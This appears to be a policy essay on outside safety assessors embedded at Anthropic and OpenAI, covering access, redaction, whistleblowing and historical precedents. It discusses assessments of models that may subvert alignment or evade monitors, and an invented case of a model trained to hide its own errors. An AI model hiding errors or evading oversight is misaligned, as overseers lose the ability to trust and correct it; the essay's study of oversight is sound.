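Anthropic announced its agreement the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stayed off limits. METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can challenge them in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

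Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers:

- **Narrow investigations.** The evaluator looks into a limited question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Wider information.** The evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that she may publicly challenge.
- **Employee-like access.** The evaluator works much as a member of staff does, with publication rights similar to those of the middle tier. METR is the only one so far.

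SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights. A careless paragraph on this subject could help someone make a weapon, but a right to redact hazardous details would address that risk. A right to approve publication also lets Anthropic withhold conclusions that contain no hazardous details.

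Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests of frontier models go wrong and who are independent, meaning that they hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. The rule on shares now needs stricter enforcement, because Anthropic recently went public and anyone can buy its shares. An assessor inside the company may also learn things that would move the share price, so a listed company's scheme needs rules on trading as well as confidentiality.

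Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work of reading internal papers and questioning staff, but it is much weaker on authority. Examiners can order a bank to hand over documents, and the bank can't dismiss them over awkward findings, whereas METR depends on an agreement that Anthropic entered into voluntarily.

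### What the access produced in November

METR's first big report under these closer relations, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on 5 November and examines how far AI is speeding up AI research at the company. A German reprint of the summary, uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, gives the dates of the work as 12 August to 29 October, so METR had begun two months before Anthropic announced the agreement. Anthropic let METR get far closer to the training recipe than most outsiders have, giving it measurements of pretraining (the long first stage of training) and reinforcement learning, figures on how the company divided its computing power, test results for internal models, forecasts for future models, and interviews.

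METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review, the main finding was that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

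The redactions were a serious loss because much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible reading, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Outsiders can't compare METR's interpretation with their own. METR acknowledges that, given the stakes, the public has to rely on its judgement far more than it should.

Anthropic's right to redact was also broader than the October announcement suggested. The announcement describes narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and architecture, but METR says Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" for this assessment. The work may have begun under earlier terms, or the announcement's list may have been only a set of examples. Either way, anyone judging such a scheme should ask for the contract and not rely on the press release alone.

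The same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers part of the company's August report. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's agreement with Anthropic therefore passes one important test of outside scrutiny, because METR published a conclusion that a developer would not welcome. However, readers can't see all the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

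### Four agreements at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Each has a defined task, though the task for a possible second METR study is not defined.

Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months. Apollo says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will look for signs that models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or the controls on them. It will assess four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. To assess the training claim, Apollo will have access to code, datasets, and results from reinforcement learning runs with the available reasoning and rewards, and will be able to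 query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. That covers most of the evidence an outsider would need to tell whether a run rewarded deception. Apollo plans two reports, which will also state what it couldn't assess.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including faults that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two have provisionally agreed on another study of OpenAI's monitoring, but not on its scope. According to Mowshowitz, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, using Hugging Face as its example. California's attorney general sued OpenAI that month, alleging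 that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, and an outside review of the incident records might have helped to settle it.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms of the four. The six-week pilot starts in early December, and a follow-up with broader access is planned for early 2027. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

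Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will use its tools to monitor and debug training runs. It will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but an assessor who reports mainly to the company adds little to public scrutiny.

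The table sets out the terms of the METR–Redwood pilot, METR's agreement with Anthropic, and OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and Transluce.

| Term | METR and Redwood at OpenAI (July–August) | METR at Anthropic (from October) | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six | No number given |
| Duration | Three weeks | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
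| What they can see | Internal code and documentation | Tools and systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and monitoring records | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests; many transcripts; safety documentation |
| Limits on access | Escorted, on devices that stay on site | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods only; OpenAI may refuse on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | OpenAI decides on any further request |
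| Control over people | Some technical staff available | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | OpenAI chooses interviewees; Apollo may suggest names | OpenAI approves Transluce's staff |
| Redaction | OpenAI may remove sensitive information | Anthropic may require narrowly defined redactions | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |
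| Public dispute | No independent disclosure of redactions | METR may challenge redactions | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions | Transluce may say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Payment | METR takes none | METR takes none | Unclear | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

OpenAI's promise not to remove evidence from Apollo's reports merely because it is unfavourable is useful but hard to enforce. Evidence that a training method encouraged deception would be unfavourable and, very probably, confidential. OpenAI could redact it on grounds of confidentiality, and nobody outside could prove it if the real reason was that the evidence was unfavourable. The reader's practical protection is Apollo's right to explain how the redaction limits its conclusions.

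The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would matter a lot if later work followed the pilot's terms. Transluce will study at least one such model, which outsiders rarely get to do. If it finds a problem there that doesn't appear in a released model, the public won't hear about it from Transluce. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that has authority over the company. The committee can also hear complaints about access and redactions.

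Transluce also promises to report what extra access it asked for, which requests OpenAI granted or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Other schemes should do the same, because such reporting takes almost no effort, discloses no secrets, and would let readers notice if a company kept refusing requests about the same subject.

### Interviews, internal chat and three dismissals

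Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors at OpenAI have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. They also have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks employees are especially valuable because they point out what an assessor has missed.

Apollo's terms with OpenAI limit its interviews with employees and what it can publish from them. Suppose an engineer wants to tell an Apollo assessor that a monitor was off for a weekend. If the engineer isn't on OpenAI's list of approved employees, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before they have a substantive conversation. If the conversation takes place, Apollo can't publish what it learned unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo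 can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

The attestation requirement has a sensible purpose, since staff misremember things and a rumour in a published report would be unfair to the company and embarrassing for the assessor. The approved list is much harder to justify. It limits assessors to people the company already considers relevant, and an engineer with bad news has to accept that her employer will know she is talking. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and that the company has a process for confirming what they learn informally, but neither arrangement helps assessors find an employee they have never heard of.

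The arguments for and against giving assessors access to internal chat are more evenly balanced. Informal messages are probably the best record of problems that never reached an official document. But they also mix safety discussions with training recipes, personal matters and legal advice, so opening all of them would defeat most attempts to limit assessors to what they need for their question. A company could instead open only the channels where staff discuss monitoring and incidents, or let assessors run searches and review the results with someone who removes unrelated material.

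In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's Hugging Face investigation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The researchers see the November programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge and argue that its structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it chooses. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in the week he left, outside auditors were bargaining with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why, given that Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

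These accounts don't directly contradict each other, since the researchers could have broken a rule and also be right about the programme. Mowshowitz takes no view on whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could have a chilling effect. That seems likely whoever is right. Employees who know that three colleagues lost their jobs over what they shared with outsiders have a strong reason to tell an assessor as little as possible. Written rules on what staff may tell assessors, with protection for anyone who follows them in good faith, would reduce their fear. Anthropic's encouragement to share information helps, but it is much vaguer than a rule.

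### Narrow tasks and small teams

Mowshowitz's broadest criticism is that none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor could find that a training run was clean and still not know whether OpenAI would delay a release when its own rules required it. He still thinks the assessors are good choices and the projects are worth doing, as long as they lead to wider ones.

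OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said on X that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. The point about standards is fair for embedding, but assessors can already build on AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce will use to describe its working conditions. A narrow pilot is also a reasonable way to learn, but Altman promised something larger when he could have announced a pilot, so OpenAI is responsible for part of the disappointment.

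Critics of Anthropic's arrangement worry mostly that the team of assessors is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and thinks Anthropic should add assessors as its models become more capable. Other security professionals quoted in the article are more positive, including John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who calls the arrangement exactly the oversight people have been asking for.

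The monitoring pilot at OpenAI took two researchers three weeks, or six person-weeks, and found several faults in one system. Six people have 312 person-weeks a year, enough for about 50 exercises of that size if they took no holidays and did nothing else. With time for reading, writing and arguing over redactions, 20 might be realistic. That is plenty to examine the most important safeguards once, but probably not enough to recheck them each time the company changes them, or to look for problems where nobody expects them. Apollo's six people have 24 person-months in all, or six for each of the four claims they will assess.

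Assessors could have AI models read the documents for them, though they would then rely partly on the kind of system they came to examine. It would also help if assessors could rerun one another's tests. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

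### Money, and working for rivals

METR takes no compensation from companies for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided model access and tokens. In August, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot.

Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but assessors still depend on the companies for access. METR received no fee for the Frontier Risk Report, yet it made compromises to keep good relations. More money from donors wouldn't change this, because donors can't grant access to Anthropic's training data. The companies also choose their assessors, which experts have told Reuters casts doubt on the assessors' independence. An independent body of the kind Harrington and Vermeulen propose would make assessors less likely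 to lose their next invitation over a critical report.

The companies' fear of leaks to rivals is more justified now that some assessors work for more than one of them. METR has seen detailed measurements of Anthropic's reinforcement learning and will now examine OpenAI's largest run. An assessor who never mentions one company's methods at the other may still ask better questions because of what she has seen, and those questions can reveal something. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR could also assign separate teams to the two companies and bar them from discussing methods, but it would lose some of the comparisons that make an experienced assessor useful.

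Attackers could also get to sensitive material through an evaluator's own computers. On 31 August METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either incident. Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their material on company-issued devices, which limits what such an attack could reach.

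## Keeping findings public: review, redaction and dissent

An assessor can see everything she asks for and still tell the public very little, because her contract controls what she may publish. A scheme that looks open can fail if the company chooses friendly assessors, sets a scope that misses the weak point, or redacts the decisive evidence, or if the assessors hold back because they want to be invited again. Readers can't see these failures happen, but they can look for signs of them, and some contract terms make them less likely.

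### Signs of a hollow report

A company that picks its own assessors can bias the findings without choosing anyone dishonest, by preferring people who share its view of which risks matter. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reviewed the policies of seven AI developers and warn that favouritism is more likely when companies select the researchers for their own access programmes. A reader can check whether an assessor has ever published a conclusion that a developer disliked or has other business with the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports another warning sign, that OpenAI approves the members of some assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the assessors' own terms confirm this.

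The best remedy is for an independent body to appoint the assessor, as Harrington and Vermeulen propose. If the company appoints the assessor instead, the contract can set a term of several years, list the only grounds for ending it early, and require a public notice giving the reasons for any early ending.

An assessment's scope can miss the weak point even when everyone is honest. Readers should compare the scope with what has recently gone wrong at the company, and what the assessor asked for with what she got. A scope can also be too big for the assessors. According to Mother Jones, the outside team investigating the Hugging Face break-in had so much material that it handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which it rated as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." The contract should let the assessor follow evidence beyond the agreed scope unless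 the company refuses in writing, and let her publish what she asked for, as Transluce plans to do.

Readers can spot redaction more easily when the assessor discloses it. METR's Frontier Risk Report opens with a short statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers should be wary of a report that lacks such a statement, or whose conclusions are much firmer than the evidence it prints. The statement relies on METR's own judgement of what was important, so it works best alongside a closed list of grounds for redaction and a neutral person who can check.

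Self-censorship by assessors is the hardest failure to detect because the company removes nothing. METR was unusually frank in admitting that it left out some unflattering claims. When assessors aren't so frank, the best evidence is their record over several years, and one who has never objected or declined deserves some suspicion. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a public list of its model evaluations, records that Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An assessor who can decline publicly has some leverage, but loses it by agreeing that either side can withdraw without public notice.

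A company's comments on a draft can also soften it. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the Hugging Face break-in and removed non-public data, though the researchers said the main conclusions had not changed. Emphasis matters to people who read only the summary. A contract can limit the company to written comments on factual errors and confidential details, and let the assessor publish those comments.

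### What confidentiality terms have allowed

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers could publish their work if it was noncommercial and OpenAI approved it in writing. They needed this approval even for a text with no confidential information, and disclosing any such information required advance written permission. OpenAI says it reviews texts for confidentiality and accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit OpenAI's decision to those grounds or set a deadline for it.

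The agreement defined confidential information very broadly, covering unreleased models, their outputs and anything the tester produced by using them. A model counted as unreleased if it was not public on the proposed date of publication, so if OpenAI shelved a model because a tester had found something alarming, the finding would stay confidential. The terms of the agreement were confidential too, so a tester might break her contract by explaining why her report was so thin. One excerpt ends the duty of secrecy after two years, except for trade secrets, which would usually include training know-how.

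American courts have enforced approval clauses even when the publication revealed no secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his earnings from a book he published without the agency's approval, although the government conceded, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The court relied on the special trust placed in intelligence officers, so an AI assessor would probably face milder penalties, but the risk might still deter a small nonprofit from publishing without approval.

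The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, asked developers about publication rights in a 2025 survey. OpenAI said evaluators could publish freely about tests of a released model but needed its approval to publish results from before release. It also had the final say on what went into its system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. xAI had commissioned no independent testing for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question.

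The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had the most generous terms on paper. It ticked options that included publication without approval and a promise to reproduce an outside report unredacted, but it also ticked publication after company review. It wrote only that it intended to share the model with evaluators, and it preferred not to name them, so outsiders cannot ask them what the terms were in practice.

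The terms became less strict in 2026. Reuters reports that Anthropic was still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October but seemed to have softened its position with some evaluators by 8 October. This suggests that at least some of the stricter terms were a bargaining position. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over full reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

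### One finding, redacted three ways

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of loss-of-control risk from AI is too young for readers to accept even a trusted assessor's verdict without seeing the evidence. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model scores well on an alignment test only because training taught it to pass. If assessors publish verdicts without evidence, other researchers can't improve on their methods, and standards never develop.

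How much a redaction costs depends on which words go. Suppose an assessor writes the following about an invented company:

> The company trains its model with a "clean-review bonus". The model checks its own work and earns a higher score if the check reports no faults. We gave each version of the model 2,000 tasks and counted those in which it hid an error it had noticed in its own work. It did so in 4% of tasks before this training and 18% afterwards. A copy that the company trained without the bonus hid errors in 5% of tasks. The company used the bonus to train the model it now sells.

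| What the company removes | What a reader can still conclude | What she can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| The name and description of the bonus | A training method made the model hide errors much more often, dropping the method nearly cured it, and the model on sale is affected | Whether other companies make the same mistake |
| All the figures and the comparison with the copy | The assessor thinks the clean-review bonus makes models hide errors, and the model on sale is affected | Whether the effect is large, or even real |
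| The whole paragraph, leaving "we discussed some training choices with the company" | Almost nothing | That there was a finding |

Readers can still do a lot with the results when the method is removed. The model hid errors in 80 tasks before the training and 360 afterwards, a difference far too large to be chance. If customers give the model a million similar tasks a day, it hides about 180,000 errors, around 130,000 more than it would have without the bonus. A regulator could act on those figures without knowing the method.

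Removing the figures is much harder to justify, because the company then tells its rivals about the method, the only commercially useful part of the paragraph, and withholds the part that shows how badly it turned out. Readers who see this pattern should suspect that the company is protecting its reputation. A contract that allows redaction of training methods but never of test results would prevent this.

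Removing the method also deprives other developers of a warning, since they may be giving similar bonuses in training without knowing the effects. The assessor can instead replace the deleted words with a vaguer description, such as "a reward that depended on the model's own account of its work". Other developers could then check their own training, while the details stayed secret. METR did something similar in 2025, when it recommended that Anthropic summarise some redacted evidence about how far its newer models had advanced. The final report mentioned an estimate that Anthropic had shared with METR and gave some details of how two of the models differed.

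If the company deletes the whole paragraph, one sentence from the assessor would still preserve much of its value: "The company removed a finding about honesty, calling it a trade secret, and that finding made our overall assessment worse."

### Terms that protect findings

Under a closed list of redaction grounds, the company can remove only the kinds of material the contract names, and the assessor can publish the rest. A reasonable list might contain customers' data, legally privileged advice, security credentials, instructions that would help someone cause serious harm, and training methods that competitors don't already know. It should also name things the company can never redact, such as how the model behaved, what incidents occurred and whether staff followed the company's own rules. "Competitively sensitive" can't be a ground by itself, since nearly everything inside a frontier developer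 is of some interest to a rival. Because a list drawn up in advance may miss a new kind of secret, the contract can let the company request an unlisted redaction, which a neutral reader would approve or reject.

The company needs time to read a draft, but without a deadline it can block publication by delaying its review. METR gave the four companies in its spring exercise a week. A contract could set ten working days, after which the assessor may publish anything the company hasn't objected to. Details of unrepaired security flaws should be held back longer. Software researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they describe it, and an assessor could do the same while publishing everything else on time.

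An assessor's right to say that the company removed something, and why, probably helps readers the most for the least burden. Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious problem, and that an assessor would find it. If there is a problem, the company redacts the evidence 80% of the time. If there isn't, it redacts something 20% of the time to protect a real secret. When the company can delete passages silently, a report that shows no problem lowers readers' estimate only from 20% to about 17%. When the assessor has to mark every redaction, a report that shows no problem lowers their estimate to zero if it has no marks and raises it to 50% if it has one.

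Readers would then think an honest company with a real secret was as likely to be dishonest as not, so the company gains if the assessor can add that the redaction didn't affect her conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) goes some way towards this. METR says it saw five passages missing from the public version of Anthropic's report, and tries to indicate which of its conclusions draw on non-public evidence.

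If the assessor thinks a redaction is wrong, she needs to be able to appeal to a neutral reader. That could be a retired judge, a government AI institute or a specialist from an evaluator with no contract at the company. The neutral reader sees only the disputed paragraphs, so the extra risk of a leak is small. METR has done a similar job on a report that Anthropic wrote about itself. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it compared the full and public versions and judged the redactions on four criteria:

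- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report

METR found the redactions justified on balance, but it had no power to overrule Anthropic and depended on Anthropic for access. When a company redacts METR's reports, a neutral third party has to review the redactions. Companies may at first accept only an advisory opinion from that reviewer, which would still put pressure on them if it were public.

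The private interviews that METR called for in October could be hard to arrange. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion to prevent leaks is having company employees observe embedded teams as they work, so the contract should keep observers out of interviews. An assessor who types her interview notes on a company laptop may also reveal her source's name to the company, so the contract should bar the company from reading them. She should choose some of her interviewees at random, so that her report doesn't immediately identify the person who complained.

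Staff who talk also need protection afterwards, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October showed. California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain safety staff who report a serious danger. It covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with the authority to act, but not conversations with a nonprofit assessor. The contract can fill the gap by allowing employees to disclose safety information to the assessor and promising not to punish anyone who does so in good faith. Assessors should also ask directly about retaliation and complaints. In its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on.

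### Safe harbour for people without a contract

Many researchers who find faults in AI models have no agreement with the developer. They use the public product, and its terms of service may forbid the tests they need. Klyman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who tries to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to assess a threat to national security. The company could suspend her account or, in principle, sue her under American laws against hacking and breaking copyright protection. Klyman and colleagues also report that the fear of suspension alone makes some researchers avoid certain subjects.

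"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two kinds of promise. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue over good-faith research that follows established rules for reporting flaws. In a technical safe harbour, it promises not to suspend or slow down the accounts of vetted researchers. None of the seven developers reviewed offered full protection. Several protected people who look for conventional security holes, but Meta kept "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith, which leaves researchers relying on the judgement of a company their findings may embarrass. OpenAI widened its protection after seeing an early draft, so the criticism evidently had some effect.

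One objection is that criminals will claim to be researchers. Klyman and colleagues answer that the legal promise covers only people who obeyed the law and the reporting rules, and a court can decide afterwards whether someone did. This answer is less convincing for suspensions than for lawsuits, because a company has to decide within hours whether to block someone who is asking its model for help with a weapon. Klyman and colleagues accept that some exemptions may need advance review, and suggest that outside reviewers help with the workload.

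Researchers have asked for this protection for years. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024, and speakers at a workshop that October repeated the request, according to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton technology policy blog. One speaker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, pointed out that nobody had settled whom to tell about a flaw in a model that many other companies build into their products. In 2026 more than 200 researchers signed a letter asking for fully independent audits and protection from reprisals for auditors, RBC-Ukraine reports.

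Embedded assessors need a safe harbour in their contracts as well. Without one, an assessor who followed every step of the review but misjudged one sentence could face a lawsuit her organisation can't afford to defend. The company could agree to take such disputes to the neutral reader first and to sue only over deliberate disclosure of listed material.

### Voluntary review of cryptography papers

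In the 1970s university researchers began publishing strong methods of encryption, which until then had been mostly the work of governments. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared this would help its targets. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and withdrew it after protests.

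The American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened a study group to look for a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended that authors voluntarily send their manuscripts to the NSA before publication. The agency would define in advance what worried it, reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors and publishers would be free to ignore the result. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would discourage research and that the NSA had not shown it was necessary.

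The review went ahead, and the NSA objected to few of the papers it saw. The review did little to stop publication when an author's employer was cautious but other people weren't. In 1989 Xerox held back a paper on encryption by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected, but the programmer John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

An AI scheme could copy the promise of reasons, the prompt reply and the mixed committee, but the balance of power would be different. The cryptographers were writing about their own discoveries and could publish without the NSA's approval, so the agency had to persuade them. An assessor learns a company's secrets under a contract, and the company can refuse to let her publish. To put her in a position similar to the cryptographers', the contract would have to let her publish over the company's objection unless the material is on the closed list.

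### Classify it or leave it alone

The argument soon spread beyond cryptography. In 1982 the Defense Department's objections led authors to withdraw about a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it opened. President Reagan settled the policy on 21 September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which is still the main American statement on the subject. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and provides that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted."

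If national security requires control of such research when it is federally funded, the government must control it by classifying it. The funding agency has to decide whether to classify the work before it awards the grant, and it reviews its grants periodically afterwards. It may restrict unclassified work only if a statute allows it. The directive therefore does not allow a vague category of research that is open but sensitive.

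NSDD-189 doesn't protect an assessor inside an AI company, because it binds government agencies and its definition of fundamental research excludes proprietary research. Most of a frontier developer's know-how is proprietary. An access scheme can still use the directive's method by settling before the work starts what will be secret and why, and treating everything else as publishable. The assessor then knows what she is agreeing to, and the company can't add a new category of secret after reading an unwelcome draft.

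The directive has been hard to enforce. In 2004 associations of American universities reported 138 cases, at 20 institutions, of research awards with troublesome clauses, including limits on publication and on foreign staff. Agencies and contractors had added these clauses to individual awards even though the general policy discouraged them. Such clauses could also cause problems for a university scientist who joins an AI scheme, because American export rules exempt fundamental research only if she is free to publish it. A sponsor may check a draft for its own proprietary information without affecting the exemption. If it can veto publication of her results, she may lose the exemption and need a licence to share her work with foreign students.

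### The bird flu papers

The closest precedent for sending redacted details only to vetted people failed. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. They submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December the US government announced that its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had advised publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The government promised to set up a way for people with a legitimate need to get the full version. *Science* said its agreement depended on a written plan for doing so.

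No such plan appeared. In February 2012, the World Health Organization brought together researchers, journals, funders and governments in Geneva. According to its report, the participants couldn't see how to quickly create a system that would settle who held the details, who could have them and on what conditions, given the many national and international laws involved. They concluded that redaction wasn't workable for these two papers and recommended publishing them in full after a delay.

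American officials had also run into legal problems. If a government agency held the unclassified details, anyone could request them under the Freedom of Information Act, and it was doubtful that an exemption applied. Export law exempts published research, so if the journals had left out the methods, sending them to a foreign laboratory might have required a licence. Many of the laboratories that wanted the details to watch for dangerous strains were in countries where the virus was circulating.

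The sensitive information had also already spread. Fouchier had presented his results at a conference in September 2011, and reviewers and colleagues had seen the manuscripts. The crucial information in each paper was only a handful of mutations, which would fit on one line.

In March 2012 the biosecurity board considered revised papers and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The authors had clarified their results, including how dangerous the viruses were, so the missing mechanism wasn't the only reason for the change. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the officials running the meeting had chosen an agenda and speakers that favoured publication. His complaint illustrates how much the choice of experts can matter. Both papers appeared by the end of June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export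 licence before publishing.

An AI scheme has some advantages over the H5N1 flu case. The company already holds the material, so nobody has to find a host for it, and a private company isn't subject to freedom of information requests. Only a few qualified second readers need to see the evidence behind a redacted safety report. The H5N1 officials tried to create a mechanism for sharing redacted details after two finished papers had reached the journals, so an AI scheme should name and vet its second readers and obtain any export licences before the assessment begins. It should also get legal advice on what happens to the material if one of those readers works for a government.

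Vetted distribution will still fail for some AI findings, as it did for flu, because too many people in too many countries need the details. Every company that trains models would have reason to learn about the clean-review bonus in the invented example, including companies in China that no American scheme is likely to admit. Once they all knew, the method would hardly be secret. The developer that discovered the problem would have to either publish at least a general description or let the others make the same mistake.

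## National research resources as a route to access

The officials who wanted to share the bird flu details with vetted scientists had nowhere to keep them. For AI, the United States is building a public platform that might fill that role, the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Academics apply to it for computing power, data and models, and one part of it is meant for sensitive material. So far that part covers medical and statistical records, not developers' secrets. But NAIRR's plan already includes vetted researchers, secure enclaves and peer review, so anyone designing a public host for AI know-how would probably start from it.

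### What the task force proposed

In 2020 Congress asked for a study of a national AI research resource. The resulting NAIRR Task Force was mainly trying to solve a shortage of money, because most universities couldn't afford the computing power and data that frontier research needed. Its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Of that, $2.25 billion would pay for computing, data and software, in rounds of $750 million every two years. The organisation running the platform would get $55–65 million a year, and an outside evaluator $5 million.

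Under the plan, the National Science Foundation (NSF) would house NAIRR, and a committee of senior officials from several agencies would set its direction. An independent body outside government would run it day to day. Universities, national laboratories and cloud companies would supply the computers.

The platform would have two zones. NAIRR-Open would be easy to get into and would serve classrooms and ordinary research. NAIRR-Secure would be one or more enclaves for legally protected data, such as health records and confidential government files. The task force based its safeguards on the statistical offices' Five Safes. They would include signed agreements, training and monitoring of users.

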